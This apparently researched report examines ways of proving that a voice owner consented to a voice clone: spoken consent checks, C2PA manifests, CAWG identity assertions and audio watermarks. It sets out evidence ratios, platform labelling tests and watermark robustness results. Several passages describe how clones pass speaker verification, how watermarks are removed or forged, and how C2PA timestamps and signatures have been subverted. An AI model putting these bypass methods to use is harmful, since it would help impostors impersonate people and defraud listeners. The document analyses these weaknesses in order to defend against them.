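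xAI introduced a similar check in May 2026. The speaker reads a verification phrase, which software transcribes as they talk, and a second step compares speaker embeddings from the phrase and the full recording. xAI's *Custom Voices* concludes that users can't clone existing recordings or other people's voices. That is too strong a claim for these two checks, given how often clones fool speaker verification. The developer documentation for xAI's *Custom Voices* also lists an audio file as the only thing that enterprise customers must submit to create a voice through its programming interface. The announced checks may therefore apply only to voices made on xAI's website, unless the company screens its enterprise customers in some other way.

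### When a clone can read the statement

A spoken statement of consent used to be good evidence because only Dora could produce speech in her voice. Cloning software can now produce it too, which makes the check circular, because a service asks for speech in Dora's voice before it will generate such speech, and an existing clone can supply it. Asking for a new sentence doesn't help, because text-to-speech can read any sentence. Comparing the recording with Dora's voice doesn't help either, because a clone is made to match it.

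The value of a passed check as evidence depends on a ratio:

evidence ratio = *P*(pass | the owner agreed) / *P*(pass | the owner did not agree)

A high ratio means a pass is strong evidence of agreement, and a ratio of 1 means it is no evidence. Suppose 95% of consenting owners pass. The verifier that Hong and colleagues tested accepted one in 10,000 ordinary impostors, which gives a ratio of 0.95/0.0001, or 9,500. It accepted between 43.1% and 82.7% of clones, so if everyone without permission used such a clone, the ratio would fall to between 1.1 and 2.2.

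This calculation assumes that the service has no other defence. It also depends on one verifier and on clones trained with 20 minutes of speech. Many people who misuse cloning services probably don't prepare a clone first, so a spoken check still stops them. But it gives little protection to someone targeted by a determined impostor.

Developers have proposed several replies.

- Saygili and colleagues' service refuses to synthesize any sentence that is currently awaiting a reading, so nobody can use its own instant clones to pass its check for professional ones. This doesn't affect speech from other companies' software.
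- Hugging Face suggests checking where the consent audio came from, using its provenance or data recorded at the moment of capture. This evidence lies outside the voice, so a better clone doesn't weaken it, but the service must be able to trust the device and software that supply it.
- Hugging Face's suggestion of a speaker-embedding check would catch Carl reading in his own voice, but often not a clone of Dora.

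An anti-spoofing detector is better suited to a consent check than to a video platform. A platform has to allow authorized clones, while a consent check can reasonably require human speech, with another route for people who can't speak. As before, the detector would be less accurate on generators that weren't in its training data, and would miss many clones and reject many honest voice owners.

Identity checks avoid the circularity if they identify the voice owner by some means other than the voice. For example, a service could contact an actor through their agency. This takes longer than reading a sentence, so it makes more sense for an advertising campaign than for a birthday message, where few people would accept it.

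Someone who can fake the spoken consent statement must already have a fairly good clone, which limits what they gain by passing the check. They may get a better clone or more convenient software. They also get a consent record that sounds like the victim. If the victim later complained, the company could produce that recording, and the victim would have to show that it was synthetic. A company that keeps such recordings should treat them as evidence to weigh alongside account details and payment records, not as proof.

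### Models that need no check

Consent checks work where a company controls the software. But anyone can download Qwen3-TTS or ZONOS3-Mini and run it on their own equipment, where no company can enforce a check. They can include Hugging Face's consent-checking code or leave it out.

These models also weaken the checks at commercial services, because they can produce the speech that a check requires. Improving every commercial service would therefore not make a spoken statement as reliable as it once was.

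Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged this problem in Claburn's report but argued that American companies should still do better. Her argument is sound for casual misuse. Running a model at home takes some skill and equipment, though less each year, and a website that clones any uploaded voice for a few dollars removes that obstacle. A commercial service can also close an account and hand its records to investigators.

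Consent records are more useful for confirming permission than for ruling it out. When someone clones a voice on a home computer, no company has a consent recording on file, whether that person is the voice's owner or a scammer.

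## Signed provenance records and C2PA

A signed provenance record can be embedded in the audio file, unlike a consent recording, which stays with the company that made the clone, where later listeners can't consult it. The best-known format for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA calls each record a manifest and uses the name Content Credentials for the public.

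### How a manifest works

According to the technical specification from C2PA (2026), a manifest has these parts:

- Assertions are separate statements about the file. One might name the software that made it, another might list edits, and another might state that AI generated the speech.
- A hard binding is an assertion that ties the manifest to one particular file. It contains a hash, which is a short code that software computes from the file's contents.
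- The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
- The claim signature covers the claim. The signing software or device produces it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have.

Changing one bit of the audio gives a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common method that produces 256-bit codes, the chance that another recording has the same hash is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>. Hashes also protect the assertions. If someone changed "AI-generated" to "recorded", that assertion would no longer match its hash in the claim. Updating the hash in the claim would break the signature, and making a new signature requires the private key.

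A certificate connects the key to its owner. It is a document in which a certificate authority, a company that checks signers, confirms that a key belongs to a particular product. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. Software that checks manifests, called a validator, needs to confirm three things:

1. The hash of the protected part of the file equals the hash in the manifest.
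2. The signature matches the claim and the signer's public key.
3. The signer's certificate comes from an authority on the trust list.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a manifest "valid" if it passes the first two checks and "trusted" if it passes all three. A valid result shows that the protected content hasn't changed since signing, but the signer could be anyone. The trusted group was still small in May 2026, when 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance program, which assesses whether products follow the standard.

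C2PA is designed not to rate a file's history as good or bad, and a signature doesn't make the contents true. In March 2024 the BBC corrected a video about gang violence in Haiti that it had published with Content Credentials. It acknowledged that the gunfire on the soundtrack was misleading and muted that passage.

### A dubbed lecture, step by step

Nadia, an imaginary lecturer, records a talk in English. Her university pays a dubbing service to produce a Spanish version in her voice. She has agreed that the university may publish the dub on its website until the end of 2027. If every program along the way supports C2PA, the record grows like this:

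| Step | What happens | What the manifest records |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Nadia uses a recorder app that signs its files | The app, the time and a hash of the English audio |
| Generation | The dubbing service makes the Spanish speech | That the service opened the English file, translated it and used AI to generate speech |
| Editing | A technician cuts an aside and adds music | The cut, and the dub and music as ingredients |
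| Publication | The university's website makes a smaller copy | The conversion and a hash of the new copy |
| Playback | A student's software checks the file and displays its history | Nothing new |

Recorder apps of this kind exist. Google's Pixel Recorder has been signing recordings since November 2025.

Each program adds a new manifest that refers to the previous one, so the file ends up with four. The student's software can check only the newest hash against the audio, because the older manifests describe earlier versions that the file no longer contains. For the earlier steps, the student relies on each program having checked the file it received.

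One incompatible program can break this chain. If the technician's editor doesn't support C2PA, it may drop the manifests or leave them attached to audio that no longer matches. C2PA (2025) acknowledges in a white paper that provenance is not always complete, because people can modify a file without updating its record.

The table has no entry for Nadia's permission or for the 2027 end date. If a student had sent Nadia's talk to the same dubbing service without asking her, the manifests could contain the same kinds of statements, with different times and hashes. Both dubs would be "trusted". From 1 January 2028, the university would no longer be authorized to have its dub on its website, but the dub's manifest would still pass every check.

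### Whose signature is it?

The signatures in Nadia's file belong to tools. According to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, the group has concentrated since version 2.0 (January 2024) on the identity of the application, service or device that signs. To identify people and organizations, it recommends the specifications of the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), since renamed the Coalition for Creator Claims and Attribution. In *C2PA & CAWG*, Perry and Scouten (2025) write that C2PA covers "what and how" and CAWG covers "who".

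CAWG's main contribution is the identity assertion, a signed statement in a manifest that links a named person or organization to the file. Under CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), the named person, or a service acting for them, signs a list of assertions that includes the file's hard binding. The tool then adds this signed statement to the manifest and signs the whole manifest as usual. Several people can each sign the same assertions or different ones.

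According to CAWG, the signature should generally mean that the named person authorized the file's production or took an active part in it. If Nadia signs the Spanish dub, her signature is good evidence that she agreed to its production. It is better evidence than a reusable consent phrase, because a voice clone cannot produce the signature, which applies to one finished recording.

| Who signs the dub | What the signature shows | What it leaves open |
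|---|---|---|
| The dubbing service | Its software made the file | Whether Nadia agreed |
| The university | The university vouches for the file | Whether Nadia agreed |
| Nadia | She authorized the file or helped make it | Where and until when others may use it |

Even Nadia's own signature doesn't establish that the voice is hers. Someone else could sign a recording of her voice under their own name, and their identity assertion would still identify them correctly. Yakoa (2025), a company proposing additions to the format, points out that the named person certifies their own role. A viewer therefore needs to know whose voice it is before they can tell whether the right person signed.

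Signing each file is also more practical for some uses than others. A narrator could approve twelve finished audiobooks, but a celebrity can't personally sign each reply before it goes out from a talking avatar that answers thousands of fans a day.

The name also needs checking. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group, publishes software for reading manifests. It says that organizations can sign with a certificate, while individuals can use an aggregator, a service that collects and verifies evidence of who they are. Its guide *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can create some kinds of identity credential for themselves, so a valid signature doesn't show that its issuer is trustworthy. The software trusts only aggregators on a list that its user supplies. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which hosts CAWG, reported in its newsletter in August 2026 that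 members were still working out a long-term plan for governing who may issue these credentials (DIF, 2026).

### Looking for a field that carries permission

The standard assertions in version 2.3 of the C2PA specification include thumbnails and depth maps, but none covers licences or permission to use someone's likeness. Earlier versions had an assertion about training AI on a file, which C2PA removed in version 2.0. C2PA (2026) stated in January that AI training and digital rights management are outside its scope, and that others are free to write extensions.

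Several extensions and proposals come closer.

| Record | What it could state | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAWG training assertion | Whether others may train AI on this file | Doesn't cover the voice in other recordings |
| CAWG metadata assertion | Copyright details and fields from other standards | No agreed format for voice permissions |
| Identity assertion | That a named person authorized this file | No uses, languages or dates |
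| Proposed likeness assertion | That the person depicted agreed | Still a proposal in March 2026 |
| Human Consent Standard | How AI companies may use a person's likeness | A separate, voluntary registry |

The metadata assertion could probably hold more than people put in it. The photo standard from IPTC, the press standards body, has long had a field for whether the photographer has releases from the people pictured. A similar field for voices would be easy to define, though a yes-or-no answer would omit most of what a licence contains.

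IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* reports that only one of 502 publishers' websites had images with the training assertion. That publisher was IPTC itself, with four images. The finding concerns images rather than synthetic voices, but it suggests that defining a new consent field may not be enough to get people to use it.

Digital Double Technologies' *Formal Comment* (2026), sent to CAWG in March, addresses the gap most directly. It argues that the identity assertion covers creators but not the consent of the person depicted, and that film companies' scans of performers were already going through live signing systems with no field for consent. The company is promoting its own consent service, so it has an interest in finding a gap, but C2PA's and CAWG's documents support the basic point.

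The company wants software to look up consent when someone uses the file, rather than read a statement fixed inside it. A fixed statement that Nadia had consented would remain in every copy after she withdrew consent. A lookup could return the current answer, just as a validator can check whether a certificate is still valid. But somebody has to run the lookup service for as long as the recording circulates, and the people checking the file have to trust that service.

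CAWG has a Consent Task Force, according to DIF's *Creator Assertions Working Group*, but CAWG's approved specifications have moved slightly away from supporting consent. Version 1.3, from August 2026, removed a field that could list the other people expected to sign a file. A university could have used that field to show that it was waiting for a lecturer's signature. DIF reported no known implementations of the field.

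Outside C2PA, RSL Media has launched the Human Consent Standard, which includes a registry where people state whether AI systems may use their likeness. One option is "allowed with terms", which can lead to a paid licence. In *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), the law firm Venable expects responsible AI companies to consult the registry voluntarily to protect their reputations. Scammers have no reason to consult it or any similar system. Venable also warns that there are already several competing systems for AI permissions.

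Somebody would also need to vouch for the contents of any consent field. C2PA separates "created" assertions, which the signing tool makes, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere. The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide *Writing assertions and actions* classes information typed by a person as gathered and doesn't attribute it to the signer. If the university typed "the speaker consented" into the dubbing service, the service's signature would protect those words from later changes but wouldn't confirm that they were true.

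### Voice companies that attach manifests

Some voice companies already use C2PA. Respeecher, which makes voice conversion software, adopted it in July 2023, and ElevenLabs followed in July 2024. HeyGen, whose products include talking avatars and dubbing, adopted it in December 2026. Of the three, only HeyGen has passed the conformance program and appears under C2PA's main trust list, so files from the other two can be valid without being trusted.

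A manifest from one of these companies can confirm where a clone came from and that AI generated it. That is useful when someone disputes a clip's origin, and it gives an investigator a company to contact. But a video site that receives ElevenLabs' clone of Michael Caine has no standard place in the manifest to look for Caine's permission. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio, which gives them a reason to attach manifests but no reason to record the speaker's consent in them.

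People who run a cloning model on their own computer can leave out the manifest. They can also sign one with a certificate they made themselves, which would at best produce a valid manifest from an unknown signer.

### Audio files and live streams

Lack of support for audio formats is no longer much of an obstacle. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification added Ogg Vorbis and better descriptions of edits to audio. Version 2.4, from April 2026, covers MP3, WAV and AIFF files. By version 2.5, released in October 2026, the specification also supported FLAC and MIDI, which stores musical notes instead of sound.

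Live media is harder to protect because there is no finished file to hash. In version 2.3, which C2PA announced for broadcasts and streaming, software divides a live video stream into short segments and protects each one. It can give every segment its own manifest, or it can authenticate a temporary session key once and sign the segments with that key, which takes much less data.

Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports that session keys added 0.56% to the bandwidth in a trial. Earlier work had reported about 5% for separate manifests on streams below 1.5 megabits per second. Unified Streaming sells streaming software, and its trial was a proof of concept for video. A voice-only stream is far smaller, so signatures of the same size would take up a larger share of it. Ordinary phone calls have no place for a manifest.

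Signing a live voice clone's audio stream would show that it came from a particular service and that nobody had replaced a segment. An impostor who used that service to speak in someone else's voice would get the same signatures.

### Platforms that strip or ignore manifests

A manifest helps listeners only if it reaches them. In October 2025 Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a manifest to eight social platforms. None preserved the manifest, and only one told users that the video wasn't real.

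Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a larger test in September 2026. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, which produced 17 files because some tools made only one kind. Fifteen of the files contained a machine-readable sign of AI, such as a C2PA manifest or a watermark. The researchers posted them on four platforms from an empty account and waited 24 hours for automatic labels.

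| Platform | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| All four | 59 | 36 (61%) |

Some of the unlabelled files came from well-known AI systems. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA data, but neither labelled the files from OpenAI, which had verifiable manifests. YouTube also failed to label a signed video from Grok, the AI system made by X's owner.

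The platforms seem to be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier test by the publication Indicator in which Instagram labelled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. But the tests used different files, and with one image and one video per tool, none of these percentages is precise.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts to check which signals remained. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still find. TikTok consistently added a new signal recording its AI label, and YouTube did so in some files. If someone downloaded Nadia's lecture and posted it elsewhere, the new copy would therefore probably lack the dubbing service's manifest. If the service had added a watermark and kept a copy of the manifest, people could sometimes use the watermark to find that copy.

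Labels were scarcer on ordinary posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts using search words such as "war" and "flood", plus some about AI, and examined 500 by hand. Of the posts they judged to be deepfakes on the political and social subjects, the platform had labeled only 33%. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers judged by eye, which can miss good fakes, so the true share with labels could be different.

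None of this measures how platforms treat audio. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded no sound-only files and set aside YouTube's labels for synthetic audio.

### Weaknesses in the signing system

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, describe the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They conclude that the underlying cryptography is sound, but that the specifications use it in ways that don't provide the promised protection. Their examples are images, but most of the weaknesses are in rules that also apply to audio.

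Many manifests include a timestamp from an outside authority that confirms when the signature existed. The most important finding for voice licences is that when Golaszewski and colleagues replaced timestamps, validators displayed the altered dates without a warning. A date that someone can change unnoticed can't show whether the audiobook narrator's publisher made a chapter before or after her licence ran out.

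The analysis also found problems with certificate revocation. If someone steals a signing key or tricks a product into signing a forgery, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate so that it is no longer trusted. However, C2PA's specification makes checking for revocation optional. Nikon revoked the certificate of one of its cameras in November 2025, after a photographer showed that the camera could sign an AI image. Months later, one of Adobe's validators still reported the signature on such an image as valid, while a different validator reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation.

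C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. The method it permits asks the certificate authority about a particular certificate, which could reveal what someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend letting validators download complete lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA currently forbids, so that nobody learns which certificate a viewer is checking.

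Revoking a certificate couldn't replace withdrawing consent in any case. A dubbing service may sign all its customers' work with the same certificate, so revoking it because Nadia changed her mind would cast doubt on the other customers' recordings.

Golaszewski and colleagues report two further problems with the files themselves. First, the specification lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded a photo's location. The researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning. Second, manifests can fail validation as they age. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA's design allows a manifest with a trusted timestamp to be validated indefinitely, but this is little help to an owner whose file has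 already failed.

The conformance program is meant to give buyers some assurance, and C2PA describes it as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, certification relies largely on companies' own reports, and nobody examines the products' source code or tests how they work. If that is right, "conforming" is a weaker guarantee than C2PA suggests, which would help explain why two conforming validators disagreed about the Nikon image.

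Version 2.3 of C2PA and the Pixel 10 Pro include several of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of the remaining ones. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Legal evidence would include a provenance record used in a dispute over a voice contract.

In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that an attacker with full control of an Android phone could produce fabricated images with valid signatures, even though the signing key never left the phone's secure hardware. Google acknowledged the vulnerability but declined to fix it, calling a fix infeasible. In another post, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan showed that someone could alter media after it had received a trusted timestamp and still keep a valid signature.

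Buchanan's phone demonstration concerned images, so it doesn't directly test signed audio. But even a recorder app that hasn't been tampered with, running on a secure phone, can confirm only that sound reached the microphone, and that sound could have come from a loudspeaker playing a clone.

### When there is no manifest

C2PA advises people to treat files with missing manifests cautiously. That is sensible if it means looking for other evidence, but people can infer very little from a missing manifest alone. A recording may have no manifest because the software never made one, a platform removed it, or someone converted the file. Casey Harrell's synthetic voice comes out of a loudspeaker, so there is no file to sign.

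A missing manifest is weak evidence that a voice clone is unauthorized. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that services sign 600 of every 1,000 authorized clones and 100 of every 1,000 unauthorized ones, and that platforms then remove 95% of the manifests in each group. Of every 1,000 clones, 970 authorized and 995 unauthorized ones would have no manifest.

| | Authorized clones without a manifest | Unauthorized clones without a manifest |
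|---|---|---|
| Before upload | 400 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| After upload | 970 of 1,000 | 995 of 1,000 |

Before upload, an unauthorized clone is 2.25 times as likely as an authorized one to lack a manifest. After upload, it is 1.03 times as likely, so a missing manifest is almost no evidence that a clone is unauthorized. If platforms preserved manifests better, a missing one would be stronger evidence, but people could still remove manifests on purpose.

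The World Privacy Forum, a US research group, warns that the absence of C2PA data can count against a file. The risk is greatest for people whose software doesn't sign its output, such as a patient who speaks through a free cloning model. Someone could also strip the manifest from a genuine recording of a politician and then dismiss the recording as a fake.

### The privacy cost of a name in every file

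An identity assertion is both most useful and most dangerous when it names a real person. Anyone who collects files with that name attached from many websites can work out what the person has made and when. C2PA's own review of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and suppression of free speech.

C2PA lets editors redact some assertions. CAWG gives the example of a human rights defender who films violence at a protest and sends the footage to an organization, which removes her name before publishing it. The manifest then records the redaction. This works if the organization acts before the file spreads, but it can't remove her name from copies others already have.

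Voice owners have their own reasons to stay anonymous. A patient may not want every message to identify them and reveal that their speech is synthetic. An actor who sells a voice for general text-to-speech may not want millions of listeners to know whose it is. In the NotebookLM dispute, for example, an identity assertion naming the actor Google says it hired would have given David Greene's friends an answer about whose voice they were hearing, but it would also have put the actor's name in every file the software produced.

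## Watermarks in the audio itself

An audio watermark, unlike a manifest, is part of the sound. It consists of changes too small for people to hear but that software can recognize later. The watermark can remain in a recording that has lost its manifest, and it can sometimes help people find the manifest again.

### How software adds and reads a mark

Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, describe a current system for marking finished speech:

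1. Software turns the recording into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy each frequency has at each moment.
2. A neural network turns the message, ten bits (zeros and ones), into a pattern across the frequencies. CRAW first repeats every bit three times so that it can correct some errors later.
3. Another network changes the spectrogram slightly to add the pattern, which repeats along the whole recording.
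4. The software undoes the changes in the tenth of the grid where they would harm the sound most, then converts the grid back into audio.

The detector makes a spectrogram of the audio, looks for the pattern at each moment, gives some moments more weight than others, and outputs ten bits. Because the pattern repeats, the detector still worked almost perfectly when Chernin and Fetaya removed 95% of a clip.

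Developers train the marking network and the detector together, and damage the audio between the two so that both learn to cope with the damage. Training tries to minimize a weighted sum:

loss = *a* × (change to the sound) + *b* × (errors in the message) + *c* × (how easily another network spots the mark)

A larger *b* makes the mark easier to read but usually easier to hear.

CRAW marks speech that already exists. In *Speaker Privacy and Security in the Big Data Era*, Chen, Lee and colleagues contrast this with training the speech generator and the detector together, so that everything the generator produces carries the mark. They think marks made this way survive more kinds of damage. Chernin and Fetaya cite a conjecture that these marks would have the same weakness, because they are also faint. Building the mark into the generator also helps with downloadable models, because anyone who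 runs a model at home can skip a separate marking step.

### "Synthetic" or an identifier

The simplest watermark carries no message, so a detector can report only whether it is present. Its presence usually means the audio is synthetic. This may be enough for a labelling rule such as Article 50, but a cloning service that marks all its output this way puts the same mark on a lecturer's authorized dub and on a scam call.

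Other marks carry an identifier. Ten bits allow 1,024 identifiers, 16 bits allow 65,536 and 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion. Longer identifiers are harder to read without errors, but short ones produce more accidental matches. On an unmarked recording, the bits the detector reads are close to random, so a given 16-bit identifier matches by accident about once in 65,536 recordings. If a platform tolerates two wrong bits because compression damages marks, the rate rises to about one in 478. With 1,000 identifiers on file, an unmarked recording would match about two of them on average. A separate test for whether any mark is present reduces these false matches.

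### From an identifier to a licence

An identifier could point to a record of what the voice owner has allowed. For example, a cloning service could put the number 40,217 into every audiobook it makes for the publisher in the narrator's voice, and a register could list the terms of her contract under that number. An online shop that receives a German edition could then read the mark, look up the number and find that the licence covers only English and Spanish.

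The register can change after the audio is finished. When the licence for an advertisement expires, the watermark stays the same, but looking it up in the register returns a different result. The lookup could therefore distinguish authorized from unauthorized use even when the audio files are identical.

For the answer to show permission, all of the following must be true:

- The detector read the right number.
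- The cloning service put the mark there, and nobody copied it from another recording.
- Somebody checked that the narrator really agreed to the terms in the register.
- Somebody updates the register when a contract ends or an owner withdraws consent.
- The shop knows enough about the recording's use to compare it with the terms.

Better watermarking helps only with the first two. The third depends on consent checks, which a clone can sometimes pass. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, far fewer than the number of recordings a busy service makes, so it would have to identify a licence rather than a file. The shop could then confirm that the publisher has a licence, but not that the narrator approved a particular chapter.

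### Marks that clones inherit

A voice owner can also mark genuine recordings before anyone clones them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking*, proposed this for platforms that publish people's speech:

1. A speaker registers with the platform and uploads recordings.
2. The platform adds the speaker's identifier to the recordings before publishing them.
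3. Someone collects the recordings and trains a clone on them. The software learns the mark along with the voice, because the mark is in every recording.
4. When the speaker finds a suspicious recording, the platform tries to read the identifier from it.

Liu and colleagues trained several text-to-speech systems on watermarked speech from one person and generated 500 sentences with each. The detector read 99.3% to 100% of the watermark's bits correctly. On clones trained on unwatermarked speech, it read 48% to 57% correctly, about the same as guessing.

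These clones learned only from marked speech. A film actor with decades of unmarked interviews online can't ensure that. The experiment also trained each system on many recordings, whereas current software needs only a short clip.

Later tests suggest that the 2023 mark would work poorly with current software, much of which uses neural codecs. When Chernin and Fetaya passed marked speech through three of these codecs, the detector missed nearly all the marks. VoiceMark, a 2025 design, puts the mark into the part of the speech code that represents the speaker, so that clones made from short clips inherit it. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) reports that VoiceMark's detector read 88% of the bits correctly after neural codecs, against 68% for the 2023 method. Neither study's comparison involved making clones, so both give only indirect evidence about whether clones inherit the marks.

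Liu and colleagues treat a matching identifier as evidence of unauthorized cloning. That goes too far, because a licensed publisher might have trained its clone on the same marked recordings. A reposted genuine interview would also carry the mark. The narrator could strengthen the evidence by giving the publisher recordings with a different identifier from the one in her public interviews. A clone with the public identifier would then probably not be the publisher's licensed work, although the identifier still wouldn't show who made it.

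### Ordinary compression and neural codecs

Ordinary compression, such as MP3, discards detail that people hardly hear, and most recent watermarks survive it. Neural codecs do more damage because they must represent sound with codes from a fixed list. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, explain that this works like rounding, so a small change to the original sound, such as a watermark, can vanish.

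*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) compared a new mark with two well-known ones, AudioSeal and WavMark, on 1,000 recordings. The new mark carries no identifier. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of unmarked recordings.

| Mark | Found after MP3, Vorbis or Opus compression | Found after a neural codec (seven tests) |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 100% | 0.9% to 100% |
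| WavMark | 83% to 100% | 0.2% to 99% |
| Juvela's mark | 80% to 97% | 63% to 98% |

In four of the seven neural tests, AudioSeal's detector found no more than 2.2% of the marks, barely above its false alarm rate. Juvela's mark never failed so badly, partly because its training included two of the codecs in the test. After three neural codecs in a row, its detector found 22% of the marks. But Juvela's mark was less reliable than AudioSeal's under ordinary compression, and after simulated room echo its detector found only 25% of the marks, compared with 82% for AudioSeal. That is a serious weakness for a voice played through a loudspeaker, as Casey Harrell's is.

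Chernin and Fetaya report the best results on neural codecs. They tested 2,620 recordings and scored detection with F1, which combines the share of marks that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Across three neural codecs, five older marks scored between 0 and 0.25, while CRAW scored between 0.83 and 0.99. If the test had equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips and the false alarm rate stayed at 1%, a score of 0.83 would mean that the detector found about 71% of the marks, and 0.25 about 15%. CRAW's training included one of the three codecs, but its lowest score came from one of the other two.

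Looking up a licence requires the whole identifier, so detecting a mark is not enough. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) measured both detection and recovery of the whole identifier for AudioSeal and their own mark, DeltaMark. In the table, "fully read" means that the detector found the mark and got all 16 bits right.

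| Processing | DeltaMark found | DeltaMark fully read | AudioSeal found | AudioSeal fully read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Light neural compression | 99.9% | 84.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Light neural compression, repeated | 89.3% | 24.6% | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Stronger neural compression | 92.5% | 37.0% | 60.5% | 0.1% |

After the stronger compression, a platform could detect a mark in 925 of 1,000 DeltaMark clips but could look up a licence for only 370 of them. It would have no reliable way to find out who had permission to make the other 555 marked clips.

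This gap also matters when results are reported as the share of individual bits read correctly. Wu and colleagues' NeuMark places its message inside a codec's own representation of speech. Averaged over six neural codec tests, its detector got 91% of the bits right, compared with 61% for AudioSeal. In the test with the most extreme compression, every method they compared did little better than guessing. Even if each bit is right 95% of the time, a full 16-bit identifier is right only 44% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

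### The cost in sound quality

Researchers often estimate sound quality with PESQ, an automatic measure that compares processed speech with the original. Scores near 4.5 mean a listener would probably notice almost no difference. The table compares each new watermark with AudioSeal, using results from the same study.

| Study | New mark | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Juvela | 4.39 | 4.34 |
| Chernin and Fetaya | 3.99 | 4.25 |
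| Brulec and colleagues | 3.32 | 4.48 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2.32 | 4.43 |

Part of the quality loss in the two lowest scores comes from a codec rather than from the marks themselves. DeltaMark and NeuMark pass the recording through a codec to add the message, and in Brulec and colleagues' test, the codec alone lowered the score to 3.89. This loss matters to someone marking an old interview, but it matters less for text-to-speech systems such as Qwen3-TTS, whose output comes from a codec's decoder anyway. Juvela adjusted only the decoder so that existing speech models could keep using the same codes. Wu and colleagues leave building their mark into a complete text-to-speech system for later work.

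Hu and colleagues give the clearest example of the trade-off, using a 32-bit message. As they trained their system harder against one neural codec, the share of bits it read correctly rose from 78.8% to 95.6% and then to 97.1%, while PESQ, a measure of speech quality, fell from 3.73 to 3.51 and then to 3.43. If bit errors are independent, the last gain of 1.5 percentage points would raise the share of identifiers read without error from 24% to 39%.

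Chernin and Fetaya reduced this drawback. Training against codecs and other damage lowered their score from 4.02 to 3.06, and their other changes raised it back to about 4. The step that protects the most sensitive parts of the sound takes 0.15 seconds per clip, which hardly matters for an audiobook but could delay a live conversation.

PESQ only estimates perceived quality, and of these studies, Juvela's also had people rate the speech. The 26 listeners whose answers counted compared watermarked speech with the originals, and none of the watermarks produced a reliable difference in their ratings.

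### When someone removes a mark

Neural codecs, noise reduction and similar processing can destroy a watermark by accident, for example during a video call, or someone can use them to remove it on purpose. Chernin and Fetaya tested the main kinds of processing, again reporting F1 scores.

| Kind of processing | Five older marks | CRAW |
|---|---|---|
| Severe MP3 compression | 0 to 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Neural codecs | 0 to 0.25 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
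| Noise reduction | 0 to 0.86 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Rebuilding the sound from a spectrogram | 0 to 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Cutting away most of the clip | 0.01 to 1.00 | 0.99 |

These scores come from general-purpose software, not from an attacker who studies CRAW for weak points. Chen and colleagues call defending watermark detectors against such an attacker an open problem. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect governments and organized criminals to be able to remove even the best marks. Their Microsoft report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, covers images, audio and video.

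How much removing a watermark helps a scammer depends on how a system treats unmarked audio. If it treats unmarked speech as human, removing a "synthetic" mark lets a clone through. If it accepts only clones with a valid licence number, removing the mark doesn't help, because the scammer's clone never had a valid number. But the second kind of system also rejects authorized clones that lose their marks in transit. With DeltaMark and the stronger neural compression, it would reject 63% of authorized clones.

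A platform needs a detector to read watermarks, but an attacker with the same detector can keep checking whether a watermark is still there. Young and colleagues recommend using several watermarks or separate keys before making a detector public. They also describe a middle course of giving access only to trusted parties, such as journalists and platforms.

### When someone forges a mark

Forging a watermark is a greater danger to a licence lookup than removing one, because a forged mark could make an unauthorized clone appear licensed, while removal leaves a recording with no known licence. If a scammer put the number 40,217 in a clone's watermark, the register would correctly show that the narrator had licensed her voice to the publisher. The clone would also sound like her, so a voice match would support the false conclusion that it was licensed.

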